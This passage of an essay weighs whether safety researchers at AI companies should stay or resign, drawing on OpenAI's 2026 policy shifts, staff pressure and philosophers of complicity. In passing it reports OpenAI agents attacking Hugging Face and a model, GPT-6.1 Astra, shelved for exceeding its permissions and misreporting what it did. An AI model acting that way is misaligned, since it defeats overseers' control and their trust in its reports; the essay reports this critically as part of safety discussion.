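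Stan reports that in July some of OpenAI's staff also promised the Guardrails Alliance a joint gift of over $200,000. The donation that Brockman dropped was about a hundred times as large, so changing one executive's mind affected the balance of money far more than their own gifts could. But Leading the Future could carry on without him, because it had also received $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

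### Support for stricter laws

OpenAI's position on state laws changed within a few weeks in spring 2026. In April it supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected AI companies from lawsuits over catastrophes if they met certain safety requirements. Gabriel Weil, a critic, told Fortune (2026) that companies would get "near total protection from liability" in return for meeting very weak requirements. In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability shield and had merely been silent about it. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reports that OpenAI also endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315.

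Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6. The law made the state the first to require outside audits of large frontier AI developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped to push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. They were judging their own influence, but a source close to the Trump administration gave their claim some support, complaining to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. The source had no obvious wish to flatter the staff, though blaming them may have been a convenient way to explain why OpenAI had become harder to deal with.

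OpenAI endorsed SB 315 two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack cannot explain the endorsement. Staff pressure or the bad publicity over SB 3444 could explain it. Anthropic had also endorsed SB 315, the stronger bill, and the Illinois House passed it unanimously, so OpenAI may have seen that it would become law anyway and preferred to be among its supporters.

The attack is a much more likely explanation for what OpenAI did next. In August, it asked California to toughen SB 53, the AI safety law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It also backed a California bill on independent audits at the last moment. In September, it supported the audit requirement in a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI had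 never before supported a federal mandate of that kind.

Curi's sources close to the companies give a less flattering reason. They say executives had accepted that some regulation was inevitable and wanted to shape it. Staff pressure may have made the change faster or larger, but by August OpenAI had strong reasons to make it even without that pressure.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which was to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. The tests measured whether the model stayed within its permissions and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

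Here the staff had influence through their ordinary work. They tested the model, the results were bad, and executives gave up a planned launch, at some loss to the company. Defenders of staying hope for this kind of influence. Neither Thomson's silent official nor his tolerated dissenter fits the case well, because the warning changed the decision.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel. Customers do not want a coding tool that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. After the Hugging Face attack, a similar incident involving a product on sale could have been disastrous for the company. But executives could act on these reasons only because someone had tested the model and they knew how it behaved. This is a stronger argument for having a good testing team than for any one person staying on it, since another competent researcher might have found the same problems.

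In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but objects that a private company should not be the one making that decision. While the company decides, safety staff's test results affect the outcome only if executives choose to act on them. If a future model is just as deceptive but a competitor is about to overtake OpenAI, the same results might not be enough to get it scrapped.

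### Access for outside evaluators

Safety staff also wanted independent evaluators to see what employees see. On September 12, 2026, Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman was matching a pledge by Anthropic, so rivalry explains the promise at least as well as staff pressure does. The details of the Hugging Face attack had also just alarmed the field. When OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak and two colleagues a few weeks later, the three asked the company not to use their dismissal as a pretext for abandoning the promise.

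OpenAI went ahead with embedded assessments, but delivered much less than Altman had described. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, named four organisations. Apollo Research sent six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce reviewed OpenAI's own alignment tests on site for six weeks (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Goodfire would analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

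According to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the evaluators could read the staff's Slack messages, and only two seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A worried employee therefore gains no private way to reach the evaluators.

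Apollo did win some protections. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a real step that nobody forced OpenAI to take, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. Korbak had worked with outside evaluators on the Hugging Face investigation, so his dismissal also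 removed someone well placed to argue from inside for wider access.

### The letters during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Staff have also backed a competitor's leaders against the government. Anthropic clashed with senior US officials in early 2026 over military uses of its models, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed the open letter against loosening limits on such uses. They wanted their own companies to hold to Anthropic's position too.

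The signers were trying to weaken a premise of the lesser-evil argument, that if one company refuses the government's terms, a rival will accept them. A company that expects this can reason that refusing would achieve nothing, because a less scrupulous firm would get the contract. If staff at the rivals publicly oppose the terms, it becomes less certain that the rivals will accept, and refusing looks less futile.

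The letter's effect is hard to judge. Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, which suggests that executives had to consider what their staff would accept. But the company's leaders had already resisted the government, so they may have wanted much the same terms as their researchers.

The signers' support was also conditional. They defended a limit on how the military could use AI, so a chief executive who later gave up that limit could not claim their backing. OpenAI's staff set no such condition on Altman's conduct when they demanded his return in 2023. A researcher who distrusts a leader can more safely back a policy the leader currently holds than back the leader.

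### Persuasion, pressure and the power to leave

| Means | Where staff used it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet persuasion | Superalignment's requests for computing power | The team did not get what OpenAI had promised |
| | Test results for GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the launch |
| Collective pressure | Criticism of Brockman's donation | He dropped the second payment |
| | Internal debate over state laws | OpenAI changed sides, with other causes also at work |
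| | The letter on military AI | No clear separate effect |
| Threat to leave | The staff letter of November 2023 | Altman returned within days |

No method succeeded every time, and what staff asked for seems to have mattered at least as much as how they asked. Brockman's donation was his own money, so OpenAI lost nothing when he kept it. An audit law applies to competitors too, so supporting one need not put OpenAI at a disadvantage. But computing power for Superalignment would have been taken from products, and full access for evaluators would have exposed the company's secrets. In both cases, staff got less than the company had promised. GPT-6.1 Astra is the main exception. In that case, safety staff had concrete test results at a time when another accident would have been very damaging.

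This pattern is based on a handful of cases, and the successes came later than the main failure. By 2026 the public was more worried about AI, and the models had begun to cause real incidents. The Superalignment team might have done better under those conditions.

It is also hard to tell whether safety staff gained influence by staying or by being able to leave. Nobody has reported that OpenAI's staff threatened a mass resignation over the donation or the state laws. But executives can anticipate departures without hearing a threat, as the investor suggested who told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep top researchers. If OpenAI's executives did so, some of the influence that safety staff seem to have gained by staying came from the company's fear of losing their colleagues.

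The case of Sutskever and Leike shows the limits of this leverage. Few researchers were harder to replace, yet OpenAI still did not give their team the computing power. Its leaders apparently worried less that two people might leave than about a large group of unhappy staff. A group can exert this kind of pressure only if its members are employees, with access to Slack and work they could stop doing, and executives believe they might leave.

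People who have already left must turn to outsiders with power over the company. In April 2025, nine former OpenAI employees joined more than 20 other experts in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company from removing itself from its nonprofit's control. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, notes that the restructuring needed both officials' approval. The following month OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and said it had talked with both attorneys general. Other groups had also lobbied against the plan, so the decision cannot be credited to the former staff alone. But they had appealed to officials who could block the plan, an option the Superalignment team did not have when it ran short of chips.

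### Whether backing Altman in 2023 earned anything

Six months after Altman's return, OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team without giving it the computing power it had promised, and several senior safety and policy staff had quit. A safety researcher might have signed the staff letter backing Altman in the hope that he would be grateful and listen to them, but these events give little support to that hope.

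The letter gave safety staff little to bargain with later. It included no demands about computing power or safety reviews, and because nearly everyone at OpenAI signed it, Altman owed safety staff no more than he owed other employees. The signers also helped reinstate Brockman, who later gave an initial $25 million to the super PAC that many OpenAI employees came to object to.

Safety staff might have fared worse if Altman had not returned, and the letter's defenders can fairly say that they only wanted to prevent a collapse. The concessions of 2026 do not strengthen their case, because they came more than two years later, after fresh pressure and a serious accident. No one involved has attributed them to gratitude for the 2023 letter.

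The letter may have helped in a different way, by showing executives that OpenAI's staff could overturn a board decision within days, which would give them a reason to take the next revolt seriously. But the staff showed this by threatening to leave together, and they could have used the same threat to demand safety commitments from Altman as a condition of his return.

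## How staff can tell a sound reason for staying from an excuse

A researcher who says "someone worse would take over if I left" may have thought hard about it, or may just want to keep a good job. Even the researcher may not know which is true. Psychologists call it "motivated reasoning" when people weigh evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want.

The lesser-evil argument is easy to misuse in this way because its second premise, that the alternative is worse, is never tested if backing the leader works. A researcher who helps keep a feared successor out of office never sees how that successor would have behaved, so they can be wrong for years without learning it. They also usually benefit from reaching one conclusion rather than the other.

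Even a modest bias can decide a close case. In an invented example, staying is right only if the chance of a worse successor is above 50 percent. A researcher's unbiased estimate would be 40 percent, but self-interest raises it by 15 points to 55, so the researcher wrongly stays. If the unbiased estimate had been 10 or 80 percent, the same bias would not have changed the decision. Asking colleagues may not remove the bias. If a hundred people make unrelated errors, the errors largely cancel out in the average, but if all hundred own shares in the same company, the average may still be 15 points too high.

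### How much money is involved

In 2025 OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received stock worth an average of $1.5 million each, according to Fortune (2026). Tech Brew's *The AI lottery is paying out early* reports that more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion in shares that autumn, an average of about $11 million each. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, so the others averaged roughly $8 million. These figures don't separate safety staff from their colleagues, and averages hide large differences, but few people could ignore sums this large.

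Employees lose their unvested shares when they leave, which gives them a reason to stay. They normally keep vested shares, which give them a reason to want the company to do well whether or not they stay. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) in July that his vested OpenAI shares, which he could not yet sell, were a "huge proportion of my net worth". He suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on their own shares.

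Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares by resigning, but he still owns shares in OpenAI, according to Mills, so he kept a financial stake in the industry. However, a warning that all the leading companies are endangering the world is unlikely to raise OpenAI's share price.

When Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, he believed he was giving up shares he had already earned, worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. He seems to have kept them, since OpenAI backed down and Sam Altman said the company had never carried out its threat to take back shares, as the journalist Getahun reported. His refusal was still a costly signal, because he expected to lose the shares when he made it. In 2025 the average OpenAI employee received stock worth about three-quarters of the nearly $2 million he had risked.

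Some AI company staff have pledged much of their stock to charity. This makes their financial motive for staying less selfish, but they may still want the company to thrive so that their shares raise more for the causes they support.

People should check a conclusion they have a financial interest in, but the interest doesn't make it wrong. A surgeon who earns money from operations may be right that a patient needs one. A contributor to the discussion of *Do you work at an AI lab?* objected to appeals that assume the right choice is obvious and anyone who stays is deceiving themselves. The contributor wrote that both assumptions are often false, and compared such appeals to a Christian telling an atheist "You already know Jesus is God".

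People who leave have interests too. They may gain an audience, a job at a rival or investors for a new company, and because they gave something up, they have a reason to believe that leaving was worth it. But some gain very little. Turner (2026) says in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he wrote it.

### What Zarkesh noticed after leaving

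While working at Anthropic, Shaya Zarkesh doubted that the company was good for the world. Even so, Zarkesh writes, "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left".

The letter hardly mentions money as a cause. Many of Anthropic's staff think of themselves as altruists, so they find it painful to consider that their work might be harmful. A low opinion of rivals spares them that pain, because it makes Anthropic's speed look necessary. As Zarkesh came to think better of other companies, he found his own work harder to defend. His colleagues were intelligent and well-intentioned, but they shared many of his biases, which made those biases difficult to see. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), he had called the company's culture a "hive mind" while he was there, but had not realised that its distrust might be turning potential partners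 into enemies.

If Zarkesh is right, giving up one's shares would not be enough to remove the bias. A researcher with no stock could still need to believe that OpenAI is reckless in order to feel good about working at Anthropic.

His change of mind is weaker evidence that his new view is correct. Hundreds of conversations after he left, with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media, made him more certain that he had been right to go. He may have learned things that Anthropic's staff don't hear. But someone who has just quit also has a reason to find such conversations convincing, and people at rival companies have a reason to present themselves as trustworthy.

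### Two experiments on biased judgement

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) how quickly a personal stake can affect judgement. Pairs of students played the two sides in a lawsuit based on a real case, in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed how much a judge had awarded, and earned a small bonus if the guess was within $5,000 of the actual award. Some students learned which side they were on before they read the case file, others only afterwards.

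When students learned their side before reading the file, the motorcyclist's side guessed about $18,600 more than the driver's side. When they learned it afterward, the gap was about $6,900. Pairs who knew their sides first failed to settle in 28 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for the other pairs. Everyone had read the same file and been offered money to be accurate. Knowing which answer would help them seems to have changed how they read the evidence.

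Explaining the bias to students did not help, because they expected their opponents to be biased but did not correct their own guesses. In an experiment where students had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap fell from about $21,800 to about $4,700, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 percent to 4 percent.

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw studied what people do after a choice turns out badly. He asked 240 business students to manage a company's research budget. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million, while the rest learned that someone else had chosen. All then saw how the division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had picked the division themselves and seen it do badly gave it about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave about $9 million. Later studies have mostly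 found the same tendency, which psychologists call escalation of commitment.

A researcher who joined a company because it seemed careful is in a similar position when the company breaks a promise. The researcher may decide that the company now needs careful people more than ever. That could be true, but Staw's students also put more into a choice because it had failed. The experiments suggest that good intentions and an awareness of bias offer little protection. The experiments cannot show how large either bias is among AI researchers, who have far more at stake than students and know far more about the question.

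### Tests a researcher can apply

Staff can start by naming the worse alternative and estimating its probability. "Someone less careful would win" is too vague to be proved wrong. A colleague could dispute a more specific claim, such as "If our chief executive left, there would be a 40 percent chance that a third of our researchers would be at xAI within a year." If the chief executive stays, nobody will find out whether that estimate was right, but the researcher who made it can also make related forecasts that can be checked later, such as whether xAI will fail to publish a safety report with its next model. If the researcher gives ten such failures by rivals a 70 percent chance each and only three happen, the original estimate is probably too high as well.

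It also helps to write down in advance what evidence would change the decision. An Anthropic researcher could reasonably reject Zarkesh's view that OpenAI showed good faith by publishing its perplexity losses, but should be able to name something OpenAI could do that would count in its favour. If the researcher dismisses every good act as public relations and treats every bad one as proof, their low opinion of OpenAI isn't based on evidence.

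Staw's result suggests asking, "If I did not work here and the company offered me this job today, would I take it?" This sets aside the wish to have been right to join. Babcock and her colleagues' result suggests listing the three weakest points in the case for staying and showing the list to someone else.

That person should work outside the company. The blogger lovkush discussed this at a party with an Anthropic researcher who worked on making models more capable. Lovkush suggested that such researchers publish the conditions on which they would leave, but the researcher replied that people would copy and paste a standard statement with no consequences. They then considered a private conversation with an outsider every six months. The researcher worried that it would feel like an inquisition, but seemed to have no good reason to refuse a one-to-one talk on their own terms. This is one conversation,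 which lovkush admits to remembering poorly, but the objection to public statements is fair. A private talk is harder to fake, as long as the outsider isn't campaigning against the company or hoping to hire the researcher.

The last test is to ask what backing the leader has achieved. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, once tried to put it under a semi-independent board, but Google refused. He then decided to earn the trust of Google's leaders so that he would be "at the table" when a safety question came up. In April 2026 Google signed a contract that let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", and its wording against autonomous weapons was not binding. Turner concludes that if Hassabis's seat at the table were as valuable as he says, it would have achieved more.

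Turner also reports evidence on the other side. In February, Google had pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Hassabis may also have prevented something worse that only those involved know about. A researcher can make this test fairer by recording in advance what they expect their support to achieve and by when. Otherwise, they can too easily count whatever happened as a success or imagine that their presence averted a disaster.

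### Writing a red line that someone can check

A red line is a condition, fixed in advance, on which a person will stop cooperating or resign. It protects against the habit of saving one's influence for a later occasion, because it settles which occasion that will be. Many people's lines are too vague to do this. Consider:

"I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously."

There will probably never be a day on which this becomes true. The company may cut one test this spring and hurry another in the autumn, and each time the researcher can decide that it is still serious enough. The person who has to judge is also the person who would lose the job. A better version might read:

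"I will resign within two weeks if the company releases a model that failed its test for deceiving evaluators, as that test stood on January 1, 2027, and does not publish its reasons within 30 days. I will check on the first day of every quarter."

Here an outsider with a copy could tell whether the event had happened and whether the researcher had acted. The date stops the company from escaping the condition by rewriting the test. The researcher should also decide what to do if managers won't say whether the model passed. The safest rule is to treat a refusal as a failure. Staff cannot count on official channels for bad news. Turner learned of the Pentagon contract from a group chat and says Google never announced it internally.

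The consequence can be milder than resignation. A researcher might write, "If outside evaluators still cannot speak privately to staff by June 30, 2027, I will keep doing my safety work but stop defending the company in public."

Hassabis raises a serious objection to fixing lines years ahead: "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". A rule written in 2027 could force a good researcher out in 2029 over something that no longer matters. Turner replies that the point of a principle is to stop people from talking themselves out of it later. The researcher can meet both concerns by allowing changes only if they are made in writing, the outsider knows about them, and they take effect after a delay of perhaps 60 days. This would let the researcher correct a mistake when not under pressure, while preventing them from abandoning the line on the night a contract is signed.

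### What people did when their lines came under pressure

In 2018 Hassabis, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and DeepMind itself signed a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought that the April 2026 contract obliged the signers to leave. A signer could answer that failing to forbid such weapons in a contract is not the same as supporting them. The pledge's wording did not settle the question, and because the military's uses would be classified, Google might never learn whether its AI had helped to build or aim such a weapon. A promise not to work for a company that sells AI to a military without a binding ban on such weapons would have been much easier to check.

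Dean had publicly backed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but stayed at Google for more than three months after the contract became known. In August he left to start a company with three colleagues. Turner praised him for honouring the pledge but acknowledged that nothing public connects his departure to the contract. Dean himself explained that a new company could make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests" (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Turner thinks signers who stayed could also have been honest by explaining publicly how staying fitted the pledge, or by saying that they no longer held it.

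Turner left soon after Google signed the deal. He had spent months trying to prevent it and had written a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, so he knew what he was waiting for. He says he would probably have stayed a few more months if Google had refused.

An Anthropic employee has published part of a list of personal red lines, some of them written before joining. They include abolishing, without a good replacement, the trust that can appoint most of Anthropic's board, and severely or wilfully violating the company's safety policy. The employee also promised not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. Anthropic later rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. Critics asked whether this crossed the line about violating the policy. The employee replied that changing a policy is not violating it, that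 the new version was better suited to the situation, and that a bad enough change would have crossed a different line, about trust in the leadership. The employee's examples of real violations included knowingly misleading content in a risk report and retaliation against someone who reports a breach.

The employee may well be right about the new policy, and the examples make the red line much easier to check. But the examples came after the dispute had begun, and the critics had understood the old policy as a promise the company could not withdraw. If the original list had said whether a weaker policy counted as a violation, the employee and the critics could have argued about whether the new policy was weaker rather than what the red line meant.

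## Whether taking part is wrong even when it reduces harm

Suppose a researcher has tested their reasons for staying and is right that, if they left, a less careful person would take the job and the world would be slightly more dangerous. Some philosophers think the researcher may still have good reason to refuse to take part.

### Williams's chemist

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will otherwise go to someone with no scruples, who would probably pursue the research more zealously. He is helping George partly because that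 other candidate alarms him.

Bernard Williams invented George for his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare, and Williams thought it obviously implied that George should take the job. In his second example, a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots the other. Utilitarianism implies that Jim should shoot.

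Williams concluded that the utilitarian answer was wrong for George and "probably right" for Jim. He objected to how utilitarians reach both answers. They hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so for them it makes no difference in itself whether Jim or a soldier pulls the trigger. Williams thought each of us is specially responsible for our own acts. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will kill twenty people, but Jim will not have made them do it. By the same reasoning, if a researcher resigns and a rival company then cuts its safety tests, the rival's executives are the ones who cut them.

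Williams used "integrity" to mean the connection between a person's actions and the convictions around which they have built their life. A utilitarian would have George count his opposition to weapons as one satisfaction among many, and give it up because a more zealous stranger would do more harm in the job. Williams called this demand "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". He argued that even when the utilitarian answer is right, adding up outcomes is not enough to establish that, because the sum leaves out whose action it is.

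George would reduce harm by doing his job with less zeal than his rival would. A safety evaluator, who tests models for dangerous behaviour, reduces harm by doing the job well, and can therefore stay without acting against their convictions. A researcher who makes models more capable, while believing that nobody should build superintelligence, is much more like George.

Jim's case differs from both because the villagers understand the offer and beg him to accept, whereas the public has not asked AI researchers to take part in a dangerous project on its behalf. Williams also left open how much it matters that the people Jim can save are standing in front of him rather than hypothetical or in the future. He admitted that examples like George's restrict the options artificially. A real researcher usually has options besides taking the job or leaving it to a zealot.

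### "If I don't, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover treated the older chemist's argument more sympathetically in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He imagined a scientist who thinks his country should not research chemical weapons but says, truthfully, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover noted that the same argument would excuse almost anything, including contract killing, but he thought it was hard for anyone who judges acts by their consequences to refute.

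Asking "What if everyone did that?" does not help much. Glover drew on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a utilitarian asking this question must describe the act fully. The question then becomes what would happen if every scientist took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and the answer is the same as for a single scientist.

Glover himself replied by considering the side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful work, while the other applicants were probably not choosing jobs by usefulness. Refusing on principle may also make weapons research a little less respectable among colleagues, whereas an applicant who was turned down would only complain about the job market. The scientist who refuses can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly, he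 has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

One person's refusal can also encourage others to refuse. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A safety researcher who openly declined to sign OpenAI's staff letter in 2023 might have eased the pressure on doubtful colleagues, even if the directors never noticed the missing name.

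These effects will not always be large enough to justify refusing. Glover conceded that an obscure scientist with a big family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. Williams was even warier of arguments from remote effects, because he had noticed that people accept weak guesses about them when the guesses support the respectable conclusion. A researcher who expects their resignation to change attitudes across the industry therefore needs as much evidence as one who expects to change a company from inside.

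Glover dealt separately with the excuse that one person's share is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Every bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice one missing bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody, yet the whole village goes hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm. He distinguished this from voting, where a vote that does not change the winner has no effect on the result.

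Speeding up AI is like taking the beans. If a hundred researchers together bring a dangerous model forward by a hundred days, each adds an average of one day. A letter to a board is more like an election, because the directors either give way or do not. But the bandit example doesn't answer the scientist's excuse that someone else would do the work. If another man had been ready to take each bandit's place, the villagers would have gone hungry even if the original bandits had refused.

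### Arendt on forgetting the evil

After the Second World War, many German officials said that they had kept their posts under Hitler to prevent something worse, and that people who withdrew from public life had shirked their responsibilities. Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had grown up in Germany, answered in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964) that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil".

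In her account, the regime introduced its measures against Jews gradually, and people accepted each one because they thought refusing would make things worse. They continued until nothing worse was possible. Anyone who reasons this way compares the next step only with its alternative and never has to judge all the steps together.

Arendt also denied that adults in political life merely obey. No leader can accomplish anything without help, so she would ask the officials "Why did you support?" instead of "Why did you obey?" This part of her argument applies fairly easily to a company, where much of a chief executive's power comes from the staff, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023.

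The rest applies much less well to AI companies. Arendt said that most of her argument concerned totalitarian government, not dictatorship in general. Under Hitler, anyone with a public role was implicated in the crimes of a state that murdered innocent people on purpose. Staff at an AI company can resign without fearing for their lives. They mostly fear an accident or misuse that their executives also want to avoid, and many informed people doubt that it will happen. The fact that working for the Nazi state was wrong therefore doesn't show that working at OpenAI is wrong. However, AI staff have less of an excuse in one respect, because Arendt excused only people who were completely powerless, and a well-paid researcher with other job offers is not.

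Her warning about forgetting is a factual claim, and David Luban, a professor of law and philosophy, examined it in *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (2021). He studied two lawyers who kept their posts in Nazi Germany, though he insisted that today's governments are not morally equivalent to Hitler's. Helmuth James von Moltke pressed the armed forces to obey international law. Bernhard Lösener helped draft the Nuremberg Laws, which stripped Jews of citizenship, and fought for clauses that reduced the number of people affected.

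Luban found that both men saved lives and kept their moral judgement, and he concluded that Arendt had got it "quite wrong". His two cases, which he calls unrepresentative, show that people can resist the corruption she described, but not how often they do. In Shaya Zarkesh's history of Anthropic, staff came to welcome research they had once doubted they should do at all. That looks more like what Arendt described, though people can also change their minds for good reasons.

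Lösener kept his principles but probably overestimated his influence. He believed he had persuaded Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to spare 20,000 Jews in mixed marriages, but Luban points out that Himmler may have had other reasons. Lösener also assumed that a Nazi zealot would replace him, although the superior who would have chosen the replacement was partly on his side. Luban thinks staying can be right, but only for people who keep resisting and have enough allies to achieve something. He agrees with Arendt that anyone else should leave.

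### Degrees of complicity

Luban judged the two lawyers with a scheme from *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora, who worked for the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin. In a later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they define complicity as an actual or potential causal contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. People who commit the wrong together are more than complicit. Someone whose involvement could not have had any effect is not complicit, though they may be to blame for something else.

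According to Lepora and Goodin, the blame for an act of complicity depends on four things:

1. How bad the main wrong is.
2. How far the person is responsible for contributing to it. They must have acted voluntarily, and known (or been in a position where they should have known) that they might be contributing to a wrong.
3. How much the act contributed, or might have contributed.
4. How far the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

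Someone who is not responsible for a wrong at all is not to blame for it. But Lepora and Goodin hold that people can be complicit in a wrong without sharing its purpose, because contributing knowingly is enough. A researcher who says "I am only here to make it safer" has therefore given a reason to blame them less, but not to excuse them entirely. A contributor's blame also depends on how bad the wrong is, rather than how wicked the main wrongdoer is. A chief executive's sincere belief that the company is being careful might make the executive less blameworthy, but it does not excuse an employee who knows better.

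Blame for complicity counts against staying, but staying can still be right overall. Luban, borrowing a phrase from Williams, says such a choice leaves a "moral remainder", meaning that something regrettable remains even when the person chose correctly.

Suppose three employees of an AI company all know that it is wrongly exposing the public to a grave risk, and all three could leave. The first two factors are then the same for each of them, and the others differ.

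| Employee | Contribution to the wrong | Shared purpose | Likely complicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Finds dangers, but a passed test helps to clear a launch and reassures the public | Low | Lowest, if executives act on the results |
| Pretraining researcher | Makes models more capable, repeatedly and in ways that are hard to undo | Medium to high | Highest |
| Signer for a distrusted leader | A single act, minor for most signers and major for a few | Low to medium | Varies with who signs and when |

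The evaluator's work can prevent harm, as when bad test results led OpenAI to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. It can also make harm easier, by clearing a model that turns out to be dangerous. Luban says Lösener's good and bad contributions were both real and did not cancel out. The same holds for an evaluator who blocks one dangerous model and clears another.

The pretraining researcher's contribution is just as large even if someone else would gladly take the job. Luban writes that we may or may not excuse someone who says another person would have done the same, but that it would be "insane to deny causation". The availability of a replacement does still matter to whether staying is justified overall.

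Shared purpose is harder to judge at an AI company than in the cases Luban discusses, because nobody at the company is aiming at a catastrophe. The relevant purpose is whatever leads the company to accept the risk, such as getting ahead of its rivals. A pretraining researcher shares that purpose fully if they are excited about winning, but only as a means if they want a careful company in the lead because every rival seems worse.

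The signer hoped to prevent something worse by helping to restore the leader. They might argue that one name among 747 contributed almost nothing. If so, they are barely complicit, but their signature also did little to prevent the worse outcome. Ilya Sutskever's signature counted for far more, so he could claim a much larger share of any good the letter did, but would also have to accept a larger share of the responsibility for what followed.

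Lepora and Goodin's scheme shows who has more to justify, but not whether they have justified it. If the possible wrong includes human extinction, even a small contribution to it is serious, but so is a small contribution to preventing it, and the lesser-evil argument rests on that second point.

### What outsiders read into an endorsement

An endorsement raises a question of honesty as well as complicity, because it affects events mainly through what other people believe. People who see someone's signature on a demand for a leader's return will usually assume the signer trusts that leader.

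Luban describes how badly even a well-informed observer can misread someone. Friedrich Reck, a conservative who hated the Nazis, followed the news closely and kept a secret diary. After the failed attempt on Hitler's life in July 1944, he condemned the plotters, including Moltke, because in his view they had given the regime cover for years. Reck almost certainly knew nothing of Moltke's legal work to prevent atrocities. If someone so hostile to the regime could mistake Moltke for a former supporter of it, less attentive Germans could easily have done so too.

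A signer can mislead people in two ways. They can sign a sentence they think is false, as anyone who respected OpenAI's directors did when they signed the 2023 letter. They can also sincerely support a demand while knowing that readers will draw a false conclusion from their signature. Rosie Campbell, for example, signed out of fear of Microsoft, but her signature could easily be read as trust in Sam Altman.

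Before signing an endorsement, a researcher can ask whether it would still work if every reader knew their real opinion of the leader. The OpenAI letter mostly would have. The directors feared losing the staff, and someone who distrusts Altman can leave for Microsoft as easily as an admirer can, so signers with doubts could probably have stated them without weakening the threat much. But an endorsement meant to reassure legislators works by conveying trust. A sceptic who gives one to keep out a worse leader is relying on deception, and has to justify the deception as well as the support. If it comes to light, people will also have less reason to believe the sceptic's next warning.

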